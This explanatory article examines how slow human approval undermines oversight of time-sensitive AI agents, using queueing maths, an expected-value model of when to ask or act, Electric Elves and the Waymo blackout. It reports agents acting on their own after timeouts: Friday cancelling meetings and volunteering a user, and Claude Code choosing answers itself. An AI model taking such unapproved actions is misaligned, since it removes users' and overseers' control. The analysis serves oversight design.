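# When human approval arrives too late: overseeing agents whose actions have a time limit

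## The problem: approval that takes longer than the opportunity lasts

Human approval is a safeguard that requires an AI system to get a person's permission before taking a particular action. It is common in AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal, such as running commands, sending messages or steering a vehicle. The safeguard relies on the action still being worth taking when the person answers. Depending on the action, that may be true for days or for only a few seconds.

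In May 2022 an intruder was copying data out of the network of a financial institution in the Middle East. The institution had a defensive AI tool from the security company Darktrace that could cut off infected machines by itself, but ran it in a mode where a person had to confirm each action. *Prevent Data Exfiltration & Know When to Respond* (Gilbertson, 2022) reports that people eventually used the tool to quarantine the machines. By then more than 300 gigabytes had left the network over about two months, and quarantining the machines could not recover the data. Slow confirmation was probably only part of the problem, because the institution did not fully understand the attack until it asked Darktrace's analysts about an alert. Gilbertson does not report how long any single confirmation took, and writes for Darktrace, which sells the automatic mode.

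Two lengths of time decide whether an approval is any use. Review latency is the time from an agent's request for approval to the moment the answer reaches it. The action window is the period in which an action still has most of its value. Suppose the window lasts W seconds, the agent sends its request r seconds after the window opens, the review takes L seconds and the action itself takes e seconds. The approval is useful only if

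r + L + e ≤ W.

For example, a login code might expire after 60 seconds. If the agent needs 5 seconds to send its request and 5 seconds to enter the code, the reviewer has 50 seconds to respond. A reviewer who answers in 52 seconds is too late, even though that is quick for an office.

### What happens between the request and the answer

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call the point where an agent pauses for permission a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. They have in mind agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but a driverless car that stops to ask a remote operator goes through much the same steps:

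1. Noticing: the agent proposes an action, and the software around it recognises that this one needs a person.
2. Notifying: the software sends the request to a screen, a phone or a queue.
3. Pick-up: somebody opens it.
4. Understanding: the reviewer works out what the agent wants to do, and in what situation.
5. Deciding: the reviewer says yes or no, or changes the proposal.
6. Returning the answer: the reply travels back and the agent resumes.

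Software detects that an action needs approval, notifies the reviewer and returns the decision to the agent, usually quickly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a typical agent action at between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, and its prototype checks each action against a set of rules in less than ten microseconds. So if a review takes ten minutes, nearly all of that is the time a person takes to get to the request, read it and decide.

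A person may take a second or a whole night to pick up a request for approval. Darktrace describes an early-morning attack by XorDDoS, malware that uses infected machines to flood other sites with traffic. The customer's tool needed a person's confirmation before acting, probably nobody was there to give it, and the infection succeeded. A queue causes similar delays even when staff are at their desks, as when robotaxis waited for remote help during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

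Reviewers who are short of time can skip understanding a proposal more easily than they can understand it faster. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after two seconds has responded quickly but may have read nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms measure the time until a person acknowledges a handoff separately from the time until that person is competently in control. It also recommends recording what the agent does during the delay. It argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. To test for this, it proposes slipping in proposals that are wrong but harmless, blocking them before they take effect, and checking whether reviewers catch them.

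### An approval can go out of date

A late approval may be worse than useless, because the situation that justified it may have changed. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) therefore start timing when the system observes its surroundings, which happens before the request. An approval that arrives one second after the request may be based on an observation that is ten seconds old.

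Shraga and colleagues measured the effect in five simulated systems, including a sensor network, a self-repairing online marketplace and a job scheduler. They took actions that an automatic checker had found acceptable and rechecked them against the state of the system eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions had become unacceptable. A two-second answer causes a lag of eight steps in a system that acts four times a second. However, the steps stand for different lengths of time in different simulators, so these rates can't be converted into minutes of human review. The study is about language models as approvers, but Shraga and colleagues point out that any slow approver of a changing system runs the same risk.

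Their remedy is to give each approval an estimated shelf life. With a few safeguards for extreme values, it is

shelf life = distance from the limit ÷ recent average change per step.

A network may be allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it now loses 4%, and that figure has recently changed by about one percentage point per step, an approval stays valid for roughly six steps. After that, the system ignores the approval and falls back on another action. With this rule, the share of approvals that had expired by the time they were used fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of that drop could come from blocking more actions, including good ones. In the sensor network, at least, the share fell to zero and average performance matched the version without the rule. The estimate is still a rule of thumb, and a sudden change can push the system past its limit before the approval expires.

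The same idea applies to human approval. A request can state how long its facts will remain true. If approval arrives after that, the software can discard it or ask again.

### How the value of an action runs out

Some actions keep their full value up to a deadline and then lose all of it. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, where dialog boxes close by themselves and login requests expire. These agents typically fail by working out the right response after the box has closed. No human reviewer is involved; the delay comes from the model's own text generation. Starting earlier did not help as long as the agent still had to generate its response inside the window, but preparing several responses beforehand and then only picking the one that matched did. With this kind of deadline, an answer one second late is worth as little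 as one an hour late, so the chance that a reviewer answers in time is a much more useful estimate than the average wait.

Other actions lose value little by little. A coding agent that needs permission to install a software package loses about a minute of work for every minute it waits, so slow approval is only an irritation. Many agents in business use seem to tolerate delay at least as well. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked closely at 20 deployed agents and found that only 5 had to respond in real time, while 7 worked with human review on a relaxed schedule. People who ran such agents said that one which takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as handing the task to a colleague.

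When harm is already under way, a longer wait for approval can allow more damage. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack, in which malware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The company had an earlier Darktrace tool, again in the mode that needs confirmation. When one computer downloaded a suspicious file, the tool recommended blocking that computer's connections to a single address and port. Nobody approved this, and as the attack went on, the tool recommended blocking all of the machine's outgoing traffic. The machine made over 160,000 failed attempts to connect to others on the network, went quiet for four days, and then planted a malicious file on 28 of them. In the end, at least 40 machines were encrypting files.

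By then, approving the first request would have achieved nothing, and the tool's remedy had become a full quarantine of every affected device. This is again the vendor's account, and its claim that the first block would have ended the attack is untested. Still, the delay increased the damage and made the necessary response more drastic, and so harder to approve lightly.

Windows differ enormously from one field to another. The entries below are rough orders of magnitude, and individual cases fall well outside them.

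| Setting | Action awaiting approval | Typical window | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Trade at the current price | Seconds | The price moves and the offer disappears |
| Driverless car at a junction | Cross when the signals are dead | Seconds to minutes | Traffic builds up behind the car |
| Coding agent | Run a command or install a package | Minutes to hours | Work stands idle |
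| Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Start treatment | Hours | The patient gets worse |

### Doing nothing is also a choice

Every system that asks for approval needs a timeout default, which is a rule for what the system does if no reviewer answers in time. It may act, refuse, or take a holding action, meaning a minor step, such as a pause, that lengthens the window without settling the decision. Doing nothing can let a situation get worse, as it did in the ransomware case, but many designers choose refusal, often without thinking of it as a choice, because it seems to leave the world as it was. The wait cost is what the company lost by leaving the decision unmade, and a system that does nothing until approved incurs that cost every time the reviewer is slow.

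There is often good reason to accept the delay, because automatic action also goes wrong. LevelBlue, another security company, describes a customer whose protection software was allowed to respond by itself. It mistook a process automation program for malware and shut it down. The next morning, the customer got in touch to explain that the program was critical. A person who knew the business might have recognised it at once.

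Existing ways of sorting actions mostly address this second danger. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software forbids some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts them by whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. The paper also describes approval fatigue, in which reviewers who get too many requests pay less attention until they approve out of habit. Neither reversibility nor potential damage captures how long an action stays worth taking. Two actions may be equally risky and equally hard to undo, but if one must be taken within five seconds and the other within five hours, sending both to the same person effectively refuses the first.

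### Where the person stands

How much latency matters also depends on the person's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each action, so every second of review delays it. A person "on the loop" watches the agent work and can step in, so good actions aren't delayed, but a bad one continues until the person intervenes. Someone who reviews the work later delays nothing but has to deal with whatever has already happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should combine several of these powers, so that they can hand over a limited task, intervene while it runs and contest the result.

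Official guidance has moved the same way. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents accepts that people cannot approve every step. It calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and also counts live monitoring and batch review as oversight. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, override their output and halt them in a safe state, but it sets no time limit for a human response. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the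 duty starts on 2 August 2028.

### Designs that do not depend on a quick answer

Several designs keep a person in charge without needing them at the critical moment. With pre-authorization, someone approves a specific kind of action in advance and states the conditions under which the approval holds. Bounded autonomy lets the agent choose its own actions within externally enforced limits, such as a spending cap or a closed-off test environment.

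Other designs change when the review happens or who does it. A holding action allows time for a proper decision, as when a stock exchange halts trading for a few minutes. In tiered escalation, a fast first reviewer can settle most cases and passes the rest to someone slower and better qualified, as some hospitals do with sepsis alerts. An automatic reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks the agent's proposal in place of a person, usually within seconds. After-the-fact audit lets the agent act first, and the reviewer can then reverse the action, compensate for it or withdraw the agent's permission.

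## Ask, wait or act: calculating what a late answer is worth

An agent that has asked for approval and received no answer can keep waiting, give up, or decide for itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) set out a way to calculate which is best. They developed it because software assistants in their own research group at the University of Southern California had first left people waiting in meeting rooms and later cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead. Their model allows for an answer that comes late or never, whereas earlier work on when a machine should hand a decision to a person mostly assumed that the person would answer promptly.

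### What goes into the calculation

The model needs estimates of the following:

- Decision quality. Let h be the average value of the person's decision and a the average value of the agent's. Both averages include the harm done by mistakes, so a can be negative. Either can change with time. For example, people can say more accurately whether they will be on time for a meeting as the meeting gets closer.
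- Response times. Let p(t) be the chance per minute that the answer arrives t minutes after the request, and S(t) the chance that no answer has come by then.
- Wait cost. Let C(t) be the total by time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the delay has done all the harm it can.
- The holding action, if there is one: how much time it buys, and at what price.

Scerri and colleagues write an agent's plan as a string of letters. H means that the agent hands the decision to a human and waits indefinitely, and A means that the agent decides by itself. In H(5)A, the agent asks, waits up to five minutes and then decides if nobody has answered. D means that the agent acts to gain more time, so an agent following HDA asks, gains time if there is no reply, and decides alone if the extra time also runs out. ADAH would suit an agent that may be too busy to decide. It tries to decide,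 gains time, tries again and finally asks a person. The agent has to work out the whole plan beforehand, because the value of asking depends on what it will do if nobody replies.

For an agent that acts at once, the expected value is

value of A = a(0) − C(0).

If the agent asks first and gives the reviewer T minutes, it is

value of H(T)A = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [h(t) − C(t)] dt + S(T) × [a(T) − C(T)].

The integral covers every moment when the answer might arrive. It multiplies the chance of an answer at that moment by the value of the person's decision minus the loss from waiting so far. The last term covers the case where no answer arrives, and the agent gets only the value of its own decision minus the loss from the full wait.

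### When another minute of waiting pays

Suppose a person's decision is worth 100 and the agent's own is worth 70. Replies take 10 minutes on average, and the chance of a reply in the next minute is always about 0.1, however long the agent has already waited. Each minute of waiting reduces the value of the decision by a fixed amount, w.

Another minute of waiting brings a 0.1 chance of gaining 30. It pays only if

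(100 − 70) × 0.1 > w,

so the agent should wait if a minute costs less than 3 and should not ask at all if it costs more. Under these assumptions the full equation shrinks to

value of H(T)A = 70 + (30 − 10w) × (1 − e^(−T/10)),

where the last bracket is the chance that the answer comes within T minutes.

| Wait cost per minute | Act at once | Ask, wait 5 minutes, then act | Ask and wait indefinitely |
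|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 62 | 50 |

A five-minute timeout is never the best choice here. If waiting is worthwhile in the first minute, it is equally worthwhile in every later minute, because the agent's position has not changed. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that if the reply rate is constant and the loss from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person indefinitely. This holds even if the total loss could become very large.

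In practice, there is usually a limit to how long an agent should wait, partly because the loss from each minute of waiting grows. People in a meeting room tolerate the first few minutes better than the next few. Suppose the loss per minute starts at zero and rises by 0.3 every minute. After 10 minutes it reaches 3, and the agent should stop waiting and decide. Asking and waiting up to 10 minutes is worth about 81, while waiting indefinitely would be worth 70, no better than never asking.

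Silence can also be a sign that the reviewer is away. If the wait cost is again a constant 1 per minute, and there is an even chance that the reviewer is away and will never answer, the first minute of waiting is worth 1.5 instead of 3. That is still more than the wait cost, but each silent minute makes it less likely that the reviewer is there. After about 7 minutes that chance has dropped to one in three, another minute is worth only 1, and the agent should stop waiting and make the decision itself. If it had started out 80% sure that the reviewer was there, it should have waited about 21 minutes. Evidence of whether the reviewer is present, such as a calendar or an "active now" light, can therefore change the right timeout a great deal.

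### What silence should mean when there is a deadline

Now suppose the agent has to enter a login code that expires in 5 minutes. Assume that waiting loses no value before then and that refusing to act is worth 0. The other numbers stay the same. The chance of a reply within 5 minutes is about 39%.

| Plan | Agent's own decision worth 70 | Agent's own decision worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 70 | −50 |
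| Ask, and refuse if nobody answers | 39 | 39 |
| Ask, and act at the last moment if nobody answers | 82 | 9 |

An agent with good judgement should ask, then act if no answer has come by the last moment that still leaves time for the action. This is worth 12 more than acting at once, so it makes sense if the harm from interrupting the reviewer is less than 12.

If the agent's unaided action is worth −50, acting when the reviewer hasn't answered by the timeout loses most of the value the reviewer adds, and refusing is much better. The two defaults differ in value by S(T) × a, where S(T) is the chance that the reviewer hasn't answered by time T and a is the value of the agent's unaided action. A slower reviewer makes this difference larger, but which default is better depends only on the sign of a.

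That rule assumes that refusing does no harm. When harm is already under way, as in a ransomware attack, the choice is between acting badly and letting the harm continue. If doing nothing were worth −80, an action worth −50 would be the better default.

Coding agents already come with defaults of both kinds. Jules, Google's coding agent, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. If the user leaves the page, Jules approves the plan itself when a timer runs out, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google later added a second agent to criticise and improve plans that no person will review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer failed tasks as a result. In the model's terms, the second agent raises *a*, which makes acting on silence a better default.

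The code editor Cursor can treat a user's silence as a refusal. Its agent may ask permission to switch modes, for instance to plan before editing. A reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough* explains that these requests expire after 15 seconds. If the user is looking at another window, the agent is told that the user rejected the switch. This seems a poor design, because the agent may drop a plan that the user wanted. Telling the agent that nobody had answered would be accurate and would leave it free to ask again.

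Timeouts on questions annoy people for a different reason: the time can run out before they finish answering. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, describes a setting that lets Anthropic's Claude Code continue by itself when a multiple-choice question goes unanswered for a given time. In the post *make claude code wait for your answer again*, a user complains that Claude Code chose its own answers after 60 seconds, and gives the setting that turns this off. According to *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a Cursor user who was answering as many as ten questions at once lost the answers already written when the time ran out.

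The calculation mostly supports these users. Little is lost for each minute a coding agent sits idle, and the agent tends to ask when it does not know what the user wants, which is when h is furthest above a. Both facts favour a long wait. The exception is a user who has gone home and would rather find a mediocre attempt in the morning than an unanswered question.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approvals without a timeout or fallback as a common mistake, because agents then stall indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. The safe choice will differ between an agent's actions, so a single default is likely to be wrong for some of them. A small open-source tool documented by sds-mode lets each approval request have its own time limit and fallback, which can be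 to approve, reject or block.

### Buying time with a holding action

In the model, a holding action turns back the clock on the wait cost. If the agent takes it at time k, gains v minutes and pays a price c, then by a later time t it has lost

C(k) + [C(t − v) − C(k − v)] + c.

The agent can't undo the harm already done by waiting, but from then on harm builds up as slowly as it did v minutes earlier. For example, if an assistant postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes of indecision do only as much harm as indecision 15 minutes before a meeting.

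A holding action, which extends the deadline, is most useful to an agent with no good fallback. In the deadline example, suppose the agent has waited 5 minutes without a reply and can extend the deadline by 10 minutes. The chance of a reply in that time is 63%. If the agent's own decision is worth 70, a reply gains 30, so the extension is worth up to 19. If the agent's own decision is worth −50, it would refuse instead, so a reply gains 100 and the extension is worth up to 63.

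The value of an extension also depends on how fast the reviewer is. Suppose again that the agent's own decision is worth 70, and consider how much the option of a 10-minute extension adds to the plan's value at the outset, before subtracting the penalty for using it. If replies average 10 minutes, the option adds about 11.5. If they average 1 minute, it adds only 0.2, because the agent will hardly ever need it. If they average 100 minutes, it adds 2.7, because the answer will probably miss the new deadline too. Scerri and colleagues likewise find that, when the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, a holding action helps most if the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low.

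No single number of holds is best in every case. Scerri and colleagues show that for any number, some combination of costs and response times makes it the best choice. Still, returns can be expected to diminish, because people find a third postponement more annoying than the first. And if wait costs are accelerating, the first hold slows them down, which leaves less for a second to save. A hold made after the deadline has passed is worthless.

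Planning ahead helps an agent decide how long to hold an action while it waits for approval. Suppose each hold does 4 units of harm, however long it lasts. One hold of 10 minutes does 4 units of harm, while five holds of 2 minutes, each taken only if there is still no answer, do about 14 on average. An agent that considers only its next step could easily choose the short holds, because each one is worthwhile at the moment of choosing. Short holds make sense if the harm depends mainly on length, as it does when a stock exchange pauses trading and everyone who wants to trade has to wait.

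### Electric Elves: the model in an office

The model grew out of Electric Elves, a project that gave every user an assistant agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could ask the user, tell the other attendees what to expect, or delay or cancel the meeting.

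In the first version, Friday learned decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, from its user's past choices. It used one tree to choose an action and another to decide whether to ask the user first. If Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer (plan H). Other people turned up for the meeting and wasted their time because the missing user's Friday had sent no word.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted on its own, which is plan H(5)A. This worked better at first, but when the system began to run around the clock it failed badly in several ways:

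- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, because the time had run out and it had to choose something.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, also after a timeout.
- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had learned too broad a rule from its examples.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.

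Only the first two of these involved the timeout. In both, the timeout passed the decision to an agent with poor judgement, which is the case in the −50 column of the deadline example. When an agent takes holding actions one by one, they can add up. The meeting was delayed almost 50 times, by about four hours in total.

The researchers replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process, a standard method that lists the situations an agent might be in, with the probabilities and penalties of moving between them, and computes the best action for each. Each meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. Wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a large penalty, and a fourth delay was effectively forbidden. For one class of meetings, Friday would ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user had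 neither replied nor set off.

Scerri and colleagues also used the simpler equations to estimate what different plans were worth. The figures below are on the researchers' own scale, and the plans use the best waiting times.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
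| Small, user at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, user at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Plan H, waiting indefinitely, scored −277 in the best case and −200 quadrillion in the worst. The size of these numbers means little because it comes from assuming that wait costs grow exponentially, but H was clearly the worst plan in every case. Asking and then acting was much better than acting at once in every case except a large meeting where the user was only a passive participant and was away from the department, so a reply would probably come too late to help.

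By these estimates, holding after asking improved the result in only one of the six cases, and by only 0.15. Yet in four of the six, the real system postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone, so that it could learn more about where the user was. The simple equations assume that the user stays put, so they cannot account for these delays. The paper reports that the equations match the system's behaviour almost exactly, but only if one ignores those early delays.

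After the change, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes. The mistakes they still made were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in a small group that included the researchers themselves. The researchers also changed the learning method, the costs and the limit on delays at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the planned sequences contributed. Some users adapted to the software too, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. A later article, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), counted privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons, alongside the question of when agents should hand over control.

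A simple timeout was good enough for another of the system's jobs. The group chose its presenters by auction, and an agent or the team leader had to decide when to close the bidding. Conditions varied little between auctions, and the researchers found that three lines of code for plan HA, which used the number of bids to estimate the quality of the agent's choice, closed them within hours of when the full planning method did. A five-minute timeout failed for meetings because conditions varied so much. Users took about five minutes to answer at their workstations but about an hour on a handheld device, and for important meetings the user's decision could be worth ten times as much as Friday's.

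To test whether this held outside offices, Scerri and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with random abilities and response times. In 70% of cases, the best plan transferred control more than once. When wait costs grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When they grew fast, it was usually to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then act. More elaborate plans were best when growth was between these extremes. The 70% figure depends on two features of the simulation that favour taking control back. Wait costs always rose exponentially, and there was always an agent that could answer instantly but less well than anyone else.

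Another experiment varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. The count was highest at intermediate penalties. When the penalty was low, mistakes hardly mattered and Friday could decide alone, and when it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out rescheduling. Higher stakes therefore do not always call for more questions. An agent needs to ask when a person's answer could change what it does and that change would be worth more than the wait.

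### When the estimates are wrong

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models of this kind could be used to decide when today's agents should act, ask or hand back control. It adds that the models would have to allow for uncertainty about what a software tool will do, whether anyone can reverse the tool's action, what the agent has permission to do, and whether a person is available. The original model takes its probabilities and values as given, so if those are badly wrong, its result can be too.

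The response time is perhaps the easiest to get wrong. In the first example, with a wait cost of 1 per minute, an agent that expects replies in 10 minutes on average should wait indefinitely, for an expected value of 90. If replies really take an hour on average, waiting indefinitely is worth only 40, compared with 70 for acting at once. A 10-minute limit would have raised the value from 40 to about 65. If the original estimate was right, the same limit lowers the value from 90 to about 83. Giving up about 7 in one case to gain about 25 in the other is reasonable, which is a good argument for a timeout even where the simple formula gives no reason for one.

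Rare disasters are harder to deal with. An agent's decision might be worth 80 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −9,920 in the other, for an average of 70. If the disaster happens once in 100 cases instead, the average is −20, and acting when no answer arrives is the wrong default. The average falls to zero at one disaster in 125 cases. It would take about 375 cases in a row without a disaster to be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that, and many agents will not have such a record for each type of action.

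Electric Elves partly addressed this problem by letting users overrule the calculation. For instance, they could forbid Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, or to move a meeting to lunchtime. The planning method put these prohibitions ahead of any gain in expected value, but they only prevent disasters that somebody has thought of.

An agent can also misjudge its own ability. In the deadline example, if it values its decision at 70 when the true value is −50, it will act if no answer comes, expecting 82 but getting 9. Refusing would have given it 39. Overconfidence also makes an agent ask too rarely. In the first example, an agent that values its decision at 90 instead of 70 will stop asking once waiting loses more than 1 per minute, although asking is worthwhile up to 3. It is safer to estimate *a* from records of how similar actions turned out than from the agent's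 own confidence.

The calculation can also overestimate the value of the person's decision. Electric Elves treated any answer from a user as correct, which was plausible for a question like "will you be on time?" but is not for a tired reviewer who approves everything. If hurried approval lowers the value of the person's decision to 75, it is worth waiting for only if each minute of delay subtracts less than 0.5.

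Finally, the model deals with one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues point out that handing a person many decisions at once lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. If several agents share a reviewer, each can calculate correctly that it should ask, but their combined requests can make response times much longer than any of them assumed.

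## Why reviewers are late: queues and sudden surges

A reviewer who needs one minute to check a request may take twenty minutes to answer it, because other requests are ahead of it in the queue. Average review time includes only the minute of work, so it can stay low while answers arrive later. The agent has to wait for the full review latency, which includes the time in the queue.

### How waiting grows with the workload

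For a single reviewer, the standard formula is

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate).

Time in system is effectively the review latency. The service rate is the number of requests the reviewer can clear in an hour of continuous work, and the arrival rate is the number that come in each hour. A reviewer who averages a minute per request has a service rate of 60 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Chance of an answer within 5 minutes |
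|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 92% |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 57% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 22% |

Going from 50 requests an hour to 57 adds 14% to the work and more than triples the time to an answer. At 57 requests, the reviewer has only about three spare minutes an hour, so when several requests arrive together, the queue takes a long time to clear. The last column comes from the same model, in which the chance that an answer takes longer than t is S(t) = e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t). An agent needs S(t) to decide whether to ask.

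The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are long, that the reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive and never takes a break, and that no agent gives up waiting. If every review took exactly one minute, the 20 minutes would fall to about 10.5. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing.

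Reviewers answer much faster when they share a queue. Ten reviewers who share 500 requests an hour are each as busy as one reviewer who gets 50, but their answers take about 1.3 minutes instead of 6, because a request waits only when all ten are occupied. A large team can therefore have excellent response times on ordinary days and still be badly prepared for a surge.

### When many agents ask at once

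Suppose 300 requests reach those ten reviewers within 10 minutes, and each reviewer clears one a minute. After 10 minutes they have answered 100, and 200 are waiting. Clearing those takes another 20 minutes if nothing else comes in, or 40 if ordinary requests keep arriving at 5 a minute.

Only about the first 30 of the 300 requests reach a reviewer within two minutes, and the average wait is about 10 minutes. Yet over the full hour, the team received only half of the 600 requests it could have cleared.

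Surges like this would hardly ever happen if requests were independent. If 800 cars each requested help once every 160 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons, reviewers would get about 5 requests a minute, and the chance of 30 or more in any given minute would be less than one in a trillion. But cars running the same software tend to have trouble with the same situations. If they need help at dark traffic signals, a power cut can make hundreds of them request it at once.

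A bigger fleet is easier to staff for when agents' requests are independent, because random ups and downs become smaller relative to the total. But if a shared cause triggers many requests at once, the surge grows in proportion to the fleet, so a bigger fleet is harder to staff for.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

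Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. The assistant only sends advice, which the car's software can reject. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

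In a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until somebody replied. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to park or return to their depots.

Meanwhile, the stopped cars were obstructing emergency crews, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff called the company's first-responder hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32, and another Waymo blocked one of their units on the way. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43, and one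 was still on hold at 5:53.

By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire truck, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Mass Transit (2026). Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had a similar but smaller problem in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

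Waymo blames the backlog of requests, though outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

### How many cars stopped

Waymo and the city published figures that seem to disagree, mostly because they count different things.

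| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the outage area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of at least 120 seconds in that area | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 | SFMTA |
| Times first responders moved a car | 2 | Waymo |
| Incidents in which first responders moved cars | At least 4 | SFMTA |

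Several accounts wrongly report the 1,593 stops as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the city. The 829 cars averaged nearly two stops each. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed.

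More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFMTA calculated that the remaining stops could have left as many as 64 cars for people to move. That fits a Waymo spokesperson's statement to KQED that roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved a car twice.

The city's count of cars moved by first responders is probably more accurate than Waymo's. It comes from the responders' own records, while Waymo counted only the cases it knew about. SFMTA thinks even its own count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

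The 42 incidents, up from 6 on the previous Saturday, include only those that people noticed and reported with a location. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One happened earlier, at 2:20 p.m., when firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking the way, though that car may have stopped for a reason other than a slow answer.

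### Why stopping in place was not safe

It is sensible for one car to wait a few seconds at a dark junction, because the wait may prevent a collision and delays hardly anyone. When many cars in the same district wait for minutes at a time, they block the streets, and most of the delay falls on other people. One city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo.

Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars also blocked each other. An answer to one car may then be useless until the car in front moves.

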